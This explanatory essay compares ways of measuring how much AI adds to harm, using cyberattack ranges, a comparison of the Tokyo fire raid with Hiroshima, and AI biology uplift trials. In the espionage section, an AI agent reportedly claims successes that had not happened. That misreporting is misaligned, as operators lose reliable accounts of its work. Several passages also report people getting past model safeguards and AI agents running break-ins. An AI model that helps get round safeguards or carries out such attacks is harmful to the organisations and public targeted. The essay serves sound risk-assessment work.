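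The newest models therefore add a lot compared with earlier ones. How much they would add to a real attack is less certain. None of the three ranges had a human defence team, and on The Last Ones the attacker began with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also switched off the two OpenAI models' safeguards, which an ordinary user would have to get around. However, AISI considers the December results a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two earlier ranges and found that performance rose with the amount of computing, without levelling off. An attacker with a bigger budget may therefore do better than the models did in these tests.

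Results from tests on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on security tasks involving actual software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. However, most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

The date of a claim matters even more here than in biology. Early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by TechInformed, still said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". By December that was no longer true of undefended networks. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

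### Better attacks, more attacks and bigger victims

A range measures an attacker's chance of success, but AI can increase harm in other ways. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide uplift into three kinds, each of which corresponds to part of the expected-harm formula:

- *Efficacy uplift* is an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds.
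- *Volume uplift* is an increase in the number of attacks, through more attackers or more attempts by each.
- *Target uplift* is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims, which mainly raises the damage per success.

The gangs whose AI let them attempt five times as many break-ins had volume uplift alone. Target uplift can be even harder to see in a test. Suppose the same 100 gangs still make two attempts a year each, but an AI lets them go after companies that would lose $4 million instead of $1 million. These companies are better defended, so the chance of success falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm still doubles, from $2 million to $4 million a year (100 × 2 × 0.005 × $4 million), but a test that measured only the success rate would show the gangs doing worse with the AI.

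Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine types of attack, starting from an estimate of the harm with little or no AI. In seven of the nine, the models of late 2025 raised the estimated harm. No single factor dominated, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. This is some evidence against judging AI by success rates alone, but it depends heavily on opinion. Nine security experts estimated the uplift for one type of attack, in two rounds separated by a discussion. For the other types, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

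The simulated experts agreed closely with the human ones about probabilities, but often gave much lower estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which determine volume and target uplift. The human experts also disagreed most among themselves about those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the work predates Mythos. The division into three kinds of uplift is more useful than the estimates.

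A small percentage increase in harm can still be a large amount of harm. Anterola and colleagues take $500 billion a year as a rough figure for worldwide damage from cybercrime without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the $500 billion figure is about right, an AI that increased the total by 1 percent would add $5 billion a year.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

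In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that the attackers had invented nothing new. This was largely consistent with Anthropic's own account, in which the group relied mostly on standard, openly available tools.

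The objection is a good reply to a claim that the methods were new, but Anthropic's main claim was about labour. If people had to do only 10 to 20 percent of the former work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened and people had to check its results. If checking took another 10 percent of the original labour, the team could run about three to five times as many operations, which would still be a large increase even if every technique were decades old.

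A better objection is that hackers have long used software that attacks thousands of computers automatically, so the proper baseline is a team with those programs, not one working by hand. Anthropic reported how much of the work its model did, but nobody outside the group knows how much less the group would have done without it.

### Attacks and repairs since the summer of 2026

For some months defenders seemed to be changing their behaviour more than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September without a comparable rise in attacks. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November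 experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability. It also said that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale, and it titled its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. This is the most direct evidence so far that a lack of new capabilities does not rule out savings in time and labour.

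It also partly vindicates AISLE. The NCSC blamed much of the change on freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers evidently did not need Mythos for this. But that only makes the gap between Mythos and smaller models less important for such attacks, and it leaves AI as a whole adding a good deal to older tools. (Better open models also raise the baseline for the next frontier model.)

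The two November statements probably describe different things, so they need not contradict each other. The first compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the second concerned old weaknesses that organisations had left unfixed. An increase in AI-assisted attacks may also overstate the increase in total attacks, because some of the attackers would have used other means if they had not had AI.

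Defenders have gained from the same models. In a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI used them to find and fix several real problems, one of which would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult transition, but think defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools. The NCSC's David Chismon is less hopeful about the near future, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Record numbers of repairs do not show who is right, because a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and the attacks the NCSC saw this autumn used familiar weaknesses.

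## Tokyo and Hiroshima: death totals, death rates and effects left uncounted

People who think the atomic bomb added little often point to Tokyo. On the night of 9 March 1945, hundreds of B-29s flew low over the city and dropped fire bombs for several hours. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives a death toll of between 80,000 and somewhat more than 100,000. The Survey's staff put the dead at Hiroshima at 70,000 to 80,000. The argument is that ordinary bombers had already killed that many people in one night, so the atomic bomb was only a quicker way of doing the same thing. In an excerpt on the history site Bunk, the historian Wellerstein notes that people have also used the comparison to defend the atomic bombings, which look less exceptional if burning cities was already an established practice.

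The estimate of 220 bombers compared the force each method needed. The Tokyo argument compares deaths, and it can mislead even if both death tolls are correct.

### Deaths and the number of people at risk

The staff of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey set the figures side by side:

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March | Average of 93 urban raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
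| Residents per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | unknown |
| Area destroyed, in square miles | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Dead or missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Dead or missing for each square mile of that area | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

Tokyo was almost four times as crowded as Hiroshima, and the fire raid destroyed more than three times as large an area, so far more people were in its path. Dividing the deaths per square mile by the residents per square mile corrects for this:

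- Hiroshima: 15,000 ÷ 35,000 = 43 percent
- Nagasaki: 20,000 ÷ 65,000 = 31 percent
- Tokyo: 5,300 ÷ 130,000 = 4 percent

On these figures, a person in the destroyed part of Hiroshima was about ten times as likely to die as a person in the burned part of Tokyo.

The percentages are rough, because the calculation treats everyone who died as a resident of the destroyed area. The densities are also rough. Hiroshima's is for the crowded 4 square miles at the centre, where three-fifths of the city's some 245,000 people lived, according to *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings*. Tokyo's implies that about 2 million people lived in the burned area, whereas Wellerstein counts 1.5 million in the districts that the bombers targeted. By Wellerstein's figures, the raid killed at most 7 percent of the people in those districts, while the atomic bomb killed 26 to 46 percent of the people in Hiroshima, about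 five times the share. That multiple may be too low, because Hiroshima's percentage is based on the population of the whole city, including outlying parts that suffered much less. A multiple between five and ten seems about right.

The totals may not have been equal either. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published estimates cluster around two sets of numbers. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In 1977 a group of Japanese and foreign scientists estimated about 140,000 and 70,000, after adding people the earlier counts had missed, such as Korean forced laborers and commuters. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's effort to count the dead, told Congress that he could offer little more than a guess. If the higher estimate is right, more people died in Hiroshima than in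 Tokyo, and the argument fails even without correcting for density. Wellerstein sees no good way to choose between the two sets and no reason to think an average would be more accurate.

### Tokyo as a baseline

The Tokyo fire raid was also extreme. It killed about 45 times as many people as the average attack in the table, because it destroyed nearly nine times the area and killed about five times as many people per square mile destroyed. If the 93 attacks include Tokyo, as they appear to, that raid accounts for nearly half of all the deaths, and the other 92 killed fewer than 1,000 people each on average.

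The atomic attack on Nagasaki is easier to compare with the average raid because both destroyed 1.8 square miles. The atomic attack used one plane instead of 173 and killed about twenty times as many people. Some of the difference in deaths may come from population density, since Nagasaki's valleys were very crowded, but the Survey gave no average density that would allow a correction.

Wellerstein points out that the Tokyo raid was the first massed, low-level night attack with fire bombs, and that it struck the most crowded city in Japan. Jon Lewis, who commented on the article, adds that dry air and high winds helped the fires spread. Another reader, Ward, replies that later raids killed far fewer people partly because most cities had cleared wide firebreaks, which also served as escape routes, and because American planes had dropped leaflets listing the next targets.

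Since marginal uplift compares a new means of harm with the best one otherwise available, Tokyo might still seem the right baseline. But the best available means is not the same as the best result it ever produced. By August the bombers could no longer count on the surprise they had in March, and Hiroshima was much less crowded than Tokyo. If they had burned the same 4.7 square miles of Hiroshima, they would have killed about 4,700 people at the average raid's rate per square mile, about 6,700 at Tokyo's 4 percent, or about 11,500 at Wellerstein's 7 percent. All three are far below 70,000. (The estimate of 220 bombers made up the difference with 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which would have had to kill about 120 people per ton. The Tokyo raid killed about 50 per ton.)

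### The Hiroshima bomb on Tokyo

Wellerstein also estimated how many people the Hiroshima bomb would have killed if the United States had dropped it on Tokyo in March 1945. He drew increasingly large circles around an aiming point on a map of the city's population density in 1940, then counted the pixels of each density zone inside each circle to get a minimum and maximum number of residents at each distance. He multiplied those numbers by the share of people who had died at the same distance in Hiroshima.

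An atomic bomb aimed at Honjo, roughly the center of the Tokyo fire raid, would have killed an estimated 213,000 to 344,000 people. If it had been aimed at Asakusa, a denser district only a kilometer away, the estimate is 267,000 to 381,000. The bomb would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the area the fire raid burned, but killed two to four times as many people as the raid did.

Wellerstein calls this a rough estimate. It does not account for differences in buildings or the time of day, or for the possibility that no firestorm would have formed. The map also dates from 1940, when Wellerstein puts Tokyo's population at about 7 million, compared with 5 million at the time of the raid in March 1945. If people had left every district at the same rate, the range would fall to about 150,000 to 270,000, still well above the toll of the fire raid.

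A third reader, Tom G, objects that the comparison is unfair because people in Tokyo knew roughly what to do in an air raid, while nobody in Hiroshima knew how to respond to an atomic flash. Many looked towards it, and the blast then threw broken glass into their faces. People also wore less in August than they would have in March, which left more skin exposed to burns.

Nagasaki's tunnel shelters give some idea of how many lives a warning might have saved. They had room for about 30 percent of the population, but only about 400 people were inside when the bomb exploded. Those people escaped injury unless they were exposed in the entrance. Full shelters might therefore have reduced the deaths by about 30 percent, to around 26,000, which would still have been 14 times the toll of the average raid.

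However, some of the surprise came from the weapon itself, because a single plane carrying an atomic bomb looked like an ordinary weather flight. After the bombings, people ran for shelter whenever they saw a plane, and one survivor told the Survey's interviewers that they went in and out so often that they had no time to eat. Surprise also raised the toll in Tokyo, where nobody had experienced a raid of that kind, so a fair correction for surprise would lower both totals.

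### The British standard city

The British Mission to Japan, which the British government sent to study the two cities, wanted a figure that did not depend on how many people lived there. The team first used records of about 15,000 Hiroshima schoolchildren to work out the chance of dying at each distance from the explosion. Few of the children were in school that morning. Most were doing war work around the city, some outdoors and some in buildings, so the team considered them a fair sample of people going about a normal day.

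The team then imagined a city with 45 people per acre everywhere, about the density of central London and the larger British cities. The last column below multiplies each death rate by the number of people who would live at that distance:

| Miles from the center of damage | Share killed | Deaths at 45 people per acre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | 95% | 5,400 |
| ¼ to ½ | 85% | 14,400 |
| ½ to ¾ | 58% | 16,400 |
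| ¾ to 1 | 35% | 13,900 |
| 1 to 1½ | 13% | 14,700 |
| 1½ to 2 | 0.5% | 800 |

The deaths add up to about 65,000, the figure the team published. More than a fifth of them would occur between 1 and 1½ miles out, where the risk was fairly low but the population would be large. As a check, the team applied the same death rates to Nagasaki's actual population and got 37,000 deaths, close to the 34,000 it had estimated from Japanese records.

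British houses would protect people better and burn less easily, and rescue services would do more. The team admitted it could only guess at the effect, but thought these differences would reduce deaths by no more than a quarter. It therefore estimated 50,000 deaths per bomb in a British city. The comparable figure for a V2, the rocket Germany fired at London, was about 15, so one atomic bomb would kill as many people as more than 3,000 V2s. Air attacks had killed about 60,000 people in Britain during the whole war.

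The same correction applies to the Tokyo raid, which killed 83,600 people. In a city with 45 people per acre, or 28,800 per square mile, the raid would have killed about 18,500. The raid and the Hiroshima bomb killed similar numbers of people in two very different cities, but in this hypothetical city one atomic bomb would have killed about 65,000, more than three times as many as the 279 bombers.

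### Radiation deaths

The Survey's staff knew that radiation had killed many people. Radiation deaths began about a week after the explosions, peaked after three or four weeks and had nearly stopped after seven or eight. Warren thought radiation had caused 7 to 8 percent of all the deaths, but most of the doctors who had spent time in the two cities thought it was at least 15 to 20 percent.

Even the higher figure understates what radiation could do, because many people suffered more than one fatal injury. The Survey's staff believed that without the blast and fire, almost as many people would have died within half a mile of the explosion, and only slightly fewer within a mile, though they would have died later. A shelter that stopped only blast and fire would therefore have saved few of the people near the center.

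Investigators in 1945 could not count illnesses that took years to appear. Long-term studies of survivors found higher than normal rates of leukemia within a few years and of other cancers over the following decades. These cancers killed far fewer people than the bombs had killed in 1945, so they hardly change the totals. But fire bombs did not cause this kind of harm, and a comparison based on deaths in the first few months leaves it out, along with lost pregnancies. Two months after the explosion, 27 percent of pregnancies in Hiroshima were ending in miscarriage, abortion or premature birth, compared with a normal rate of 6 percent, although radiation was not the only cause.

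### Fire damage in American war plans

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden argues that for more than half a century after the war, American planners predicted the blast damage from nuclear weapons but ignored the fire damage. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises the book alongside declassified documents. Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would destroy.

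Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that fire doubles the damage. Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes a higher figure from her book, that a firestorm would reach "two to five times farther than blast damage". That would mean 4 to 25 times the area, because area grows with the square of distance. *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) concludes that planners who counted only blast could demand far more weapons than they needed.

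The habit of counting blast but not fire began with the way investigators measured damage. In *Book Review on Fire*, the physicist Brode (2005) says that the Survey's teams in Japan were told to measure blast, and that some of them complained in their reports that fire damage got in the way. The British Mission to Japan also counted only blast when it estimated that one bomb would wreck about 30,000 British houses, though it warned about fire separately. By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had a numerical system for predicting how well different targets would withstand blast. Before a test in 1953, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so they could see the blast damage more clearly.

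Some officials objected when the military drew up its first combined plan for nuclear war in 1960. The head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, wrote that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms". George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that the planners had used blast as their only measure of damage. In a June 1961 study, the planning staff wrote instead that firestorms "may or may not occur", and gave Nagasaki as an example of a city without one.

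Nagasaki was a poor example. Eden, following the physicist Theodore Postol, argues that a mass fire burned there, with the valley acting as a fireplace and flue. The Survey's staff disagreed, but their own figures show that fire could do great damage without a firestorm. Of the 14,146 homes that Japanese officials counted as completely destroyed, 11,494 had burned, though the blast had probably wrecked many of them first.

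In 1983 Brode and a colleague, Richard Small, argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Brode's group developed a method, but Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, who told Eden that "fire is gravy," ended the research in the early 1990s.

In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review of Eden's book, Zimmerman (2005) objects that blast destroyed more of Hiroshima than fire did and that nobody could calculate fire damage reliably before the 1980s. Zimmerman also accuses Eden of seeing a conspiracy. In *Book Review on Fire*, Eden (2005) denies this and says the book is about entrenched ways of thinking.

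Zimmerman is right about Hiroshima, where fire burned out 4.4 square miles but blast severely damaged wooden houses over about 6. Leaving out fire made little difference to estimates for the bombs of 1945, but much more to estimates for the larger weapons that replaced them, because heat becomes more important as bombs grow. By the cube-root rule that Bernard Brodie used for blast, a bomb 20 times as powerful as Hiroshima's does the same blast damage 2.7 times as far away. The reach of heat increases with the square root of the bomb's power if the air absorbs none of the heat, so the same bomb delivers the same heat up to 4.5 times as far away. Replying to the letters in *Book Review on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) describes very large weapons as mainly incendiary and accepts Eden's evidence that the planning agencies did not change for five decades, even when they had good new information.

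Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich agree in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (2015) that planners left fire out of their calculations because it was hard to quantify, whereas predicting blast required less information about the target. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that existing models still cannot capture how rubble, humidity and terrain affect the spread of fire, especially in cities.

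A planner who leaves out an uncertain effect in practice counts it as zero. Suppose a bomb's blast would destroy 10 square miles, and there is an even chance of a firestorm that would raise the total to 40. On average the bomb destroys 25 square miles. A planner who counts only blast would order 20 bombs to destroy 200 square miles, when 8 would be enough on average.

Planners who must be sure of destroying every target have some reason to count only blast, because a fire might not start. But leaving out fire is a mistake when estimating deaths, since it probably makes the weapon look less deadly than it is. Officials nevertheless estimated casualties this way. In 1957 an adviser who had considered only blast told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that a successful attack on the Soviet Union would cause tens of millions of casualties.

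## Desk-based biology studies: how the choice of measure changes the answer

War planners who counted only blast estimated less damage from a bomb than they would have if they had also counted fire. Researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological weapons also have to choose what to count. They can't let anyone try to make a weapon, so most of them give people a task at a desk, such as writing a plan or answering questions about laboratory work, and ask experts to score the result. They can then compare average scores, the share of people who do well, the best result or the time taken, and the same data can look reassuring on one of these measures and worrying on another.

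### Two trials from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which researchers played attackers. The exercise had four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and three teams of three people worked on each. One of the three teams could use only the internet, while the other two could also use a chatbot, a different one for each team. Each of the 12 teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. RAND suggested that each team include someone with experience in biology, so the exercise did not test how much a chatbot helps novices.

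Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the two groups' ratings and took the square root, which lowers the score of a plan that is very weak in one area. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88, but RAND's method gave it 2.37.

In RAND's study, teams with only the internet had an average score of 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time, far above the usual limit of 5 percent. The confidence interval calculated from the 12 scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better, so RAND could not rule out that a chatbot raises the average score by nearly a quarter.

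The chatbots also refused many questions, and several teams went back to ordinary searching. The exercise was therefore a fair test of the products as the public could use them in the summer of 2023, but it is weak evidence of what the same models could do without safeguards. Mouton and colleagues warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Yet Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a much stronger conclusion from RAND's publication of the results, one that twelve plans could not support: such models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

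OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Specialists scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which group it came from. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard people found it.

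With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low for everyone. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gains therefore don't show that experts benefit more from AI than students do.

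OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, and described the uplift as "at most" mild. It had applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when researchers run many tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of the 50 would still pass the 5 percent threshold by luck. Correcting for all 50 lowers the threshold to 0.1 percent, which is 5 percent divided by 50. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

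OpenAI's staff were also surprised by how much dangerous material people could find with a quick search. Biological attacks are nonetheless rare, so the staff suspected that a lack of laboratory access and practical skill holds attackers back more than a lack of information does. If so, even an AI that greatly improved people's results in a desk-based study might add little to the danger.

### Four experts against one

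Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction, which is meant to stop researchers from trying dozens of comparisons and reporting whichever one works. Marcus argued that OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether people with the model were more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. According to OpenAI's own footnote, the difference would have been statistically significant under that test.

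Marcus is mostly right. Choosing total accuracy only because it gave a striking result would be wrong, but accuracy was the outcome OpenAI listed first and discussed most. OpenAI conceded that its statistical methods guard against false alarms, although missing a real danger may do far more harm. Marcus proposed using a larger group of experts and a single test announced in advance, which would have settled the matter better than either reading of the existing data.

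A second argument is weaker because it rests on only five successes. On one of the five tasks, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and Marcus suggested the model might have made experts four times as likely to succeed. But if GPT-4 made no difference and the same five people would have succeeded in either group, dividing the 50 experts at random would still put at least four of the five in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. If one of the four successful experts with GPT-4 had been in the other group, the result would have been three against two.

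The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points worse with GPT-4 to 31 points better, so four successes with GPT-4 against one without it can't show either that the model helped or that it was harmless. If GPT-4 raised the success rate from 4 to 16 percent, a trial would need about 160 experts in each group to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the change. Marcus also picked this task from five after seeing the results, and "success" meant a score of at least 8, so an incomplete answer could count.

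Marcus notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss. But the same 50 people did all five. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few unusually good biologists, they would probably have raised its scores on every task, so the five results are closer to one or two coin tosses' worth of evidence than to five. The gain in total accuracy is better evidence than either the four-to-one ratio or the coin tosses, because it uses every score.

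### Averages, thresholds and best performers

OpenAI also counted how many people reached 8 points, because an average can hide the people who matter most. In an invented trial, 100 people do a task with a model and 100 do it with only the internet:

| Score out of 10 | Internet only | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 people | 60 people |
| 5 | 30 people | 30 people |
| 7 | 8 people | 4 people |
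| 9 | 2 people | 6 people |
| **Average score** | **4.04** | **4.12** |
| **People scoring 8 or more** | **2** | **6** |

The average rises by 0.08 points, which most readers would consider negligible, but the number of people above the threshold triples. A trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect the change in the average with 95 percent power. It would need about 620 in each group to detect the change in the number above the threshold, still far more than any of these studies had.

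If the model instead helped the 60 weakest people score 5 rather than 3, the average would rise by 1.2 points without anyone new reaching 8. That increase matters only if weak plans can lead to harm. If an attack fails unless nearly everything is right, the average gives a lot of weight to improvements that make no practical difference.

A threshold measures danger only if it is set at the right score, and nobody knows what that score is. OpenAI wrote that in principle only a 10 meant success, but on four of the five tasks hardly anyone scored 9 or 10, so it used 8 and got similar results with 7. A threshold also discards information. With a threshold of 8, a rise from 2 to 7 counts as no change, while a rise from 7 to 8 counts as a success.

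The share of people above a threshold also has to be multiplied by the number who might try, because rates and totals can give different impressions, as they did for deaths in Tokyo and Hiroshima. Suppose 100 experts and 10,000 novices attempt a task. Raising the experts' success rate from 4 to 16 percent adds 12 successes, while raising the novices' rate from 0.1 to 0.4 percent adds 30. Yet an uplift study with 50 novices would probably have no successes in either group.

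Some people prefer to look at the best performer, since a single capable attacker could do enormous harm. RAND's exercise gives this approach some support, because the best of the 12 plans, at 5.11, came from a team with a chatbot even though those teams did slightly worse on average. But the worst plan, at 1.98, also came from a team with a chatbot. Eight of the 12 teams had one, so they would produce the best plan two times in three by chance alone.

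RAND ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of either biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third was good at getting around safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The team also got most of its biology from scientific papers, not from the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

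A similar question is whether to score a model on its average answer or its best one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic describes a test of unusual biological knowledge on which the model averaged 0.45 out of 1. When Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question, the score rose to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is sensible for questions nobody can easily check. But in a cyberattack, the attacker can run the code and see whether it works, so the best attempt matters more.

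An AI can also help by saving time. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did not do this, as each task took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without it. One RAND team thought its chatbot "just saves time", but RAND gave every team the same limits and scored only the plans, so finishing early would not have raised a team's score. Time savings could let an attacker make more attempts, as they did for the criminal gangs. They matter less if reading takes a few days and the laboratory work takes months.

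### The safeguard decisions of 2025

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

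Counting critical errors was a useful addition, because a plan can score highly and still contain one mistake that would ruin it. But the groups were so small that one very able person could have noticeably changed a group's average. The same system card also reports that a biosecurity expert tested Opus 4 for two days and thought it was unlikely to help experts to a seriously worrying degree, but Anthropic's concern was about people with a basic scientific education.

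In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including automatic filters for dangerous biological questions and tighter protection against theft of the model. It said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon.

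Since early 2024, the models had become much better, and Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. RAND and OpenAI had asked whether their data showed that a model helped, whereas Anthropic asked whether its data showed that the model did *not* help enough to matter. A small trial often can't show either, so the conclusion depends on the starting assumption. If RAND had set half a point as the largest harmless gain, its data would not have ruled out a larger one, and under Anthropic's rule the chatbots it tested would have needed safeguards too.

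OpenAI soon took a similar step. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It then classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and do multi-step research, as having "High capability" in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains that this classification meant OpenAI saw a risk that the model could meaningfully help novices.

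By the end of the year, RAND had also published a view opposite to the one people had drawn from its 2024 exercise. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people are supposed to learn only by doing. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. A single case shows that this is possible, but not how many people could do it, or how many more could with AI.

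### Novices, experts and models in 2026

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI access could choose among several leading models. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through six sets of written questions, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer computing tasks from two further sets, usually one each, either with or without the models.

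The models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the success rate was about 3.4 times as high. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. However, the written results come from a small number of people answering many questions, so it is somewhat uncertain how well they apply to other novices.

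Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, they scored 53 percent and the internet group scored 58 percent, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models gave no advantage there because every participant had been given the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of the models' benefit may come from finding the right source, and a librarian or a lucky search could provide some of that benefit.

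Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and novices using models beat the experts on three. On one test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41 percent and the experts 31 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent, so some novices would have done better to copy the model's answer.

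People were also bad at knowing when they were right. Novices who said they were 100 percent confident were correct about 45 percent of the time with models and about 35 percent without them. This is slightly reassuring, because an attacker who can't tell a good plan from a bad one may waste a lot of effort on the bad one.

The most alarming figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who write in their paper's summary that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Their data support a weaker claim. They used a language model to sort participants' written comments, and 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards. Some participants also had experience in testing models, which would have helped them.

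The sorting may be unreliable, because it identified signs of a model refusing to answer among 22 percent of participants who worked without models, nearly as many as the 25 percent among those who had them. The safeguards did not stop novices from getting useful answers, but the study does not show that nine in ten people found them easy to get around.

In a later trial, described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, but the evaluators did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The model therefore added a great deal to the average score but nothing to the number of fully viable plans. Even so, people who score 0.64 may need less help from the next model to produce a fully viable plan.

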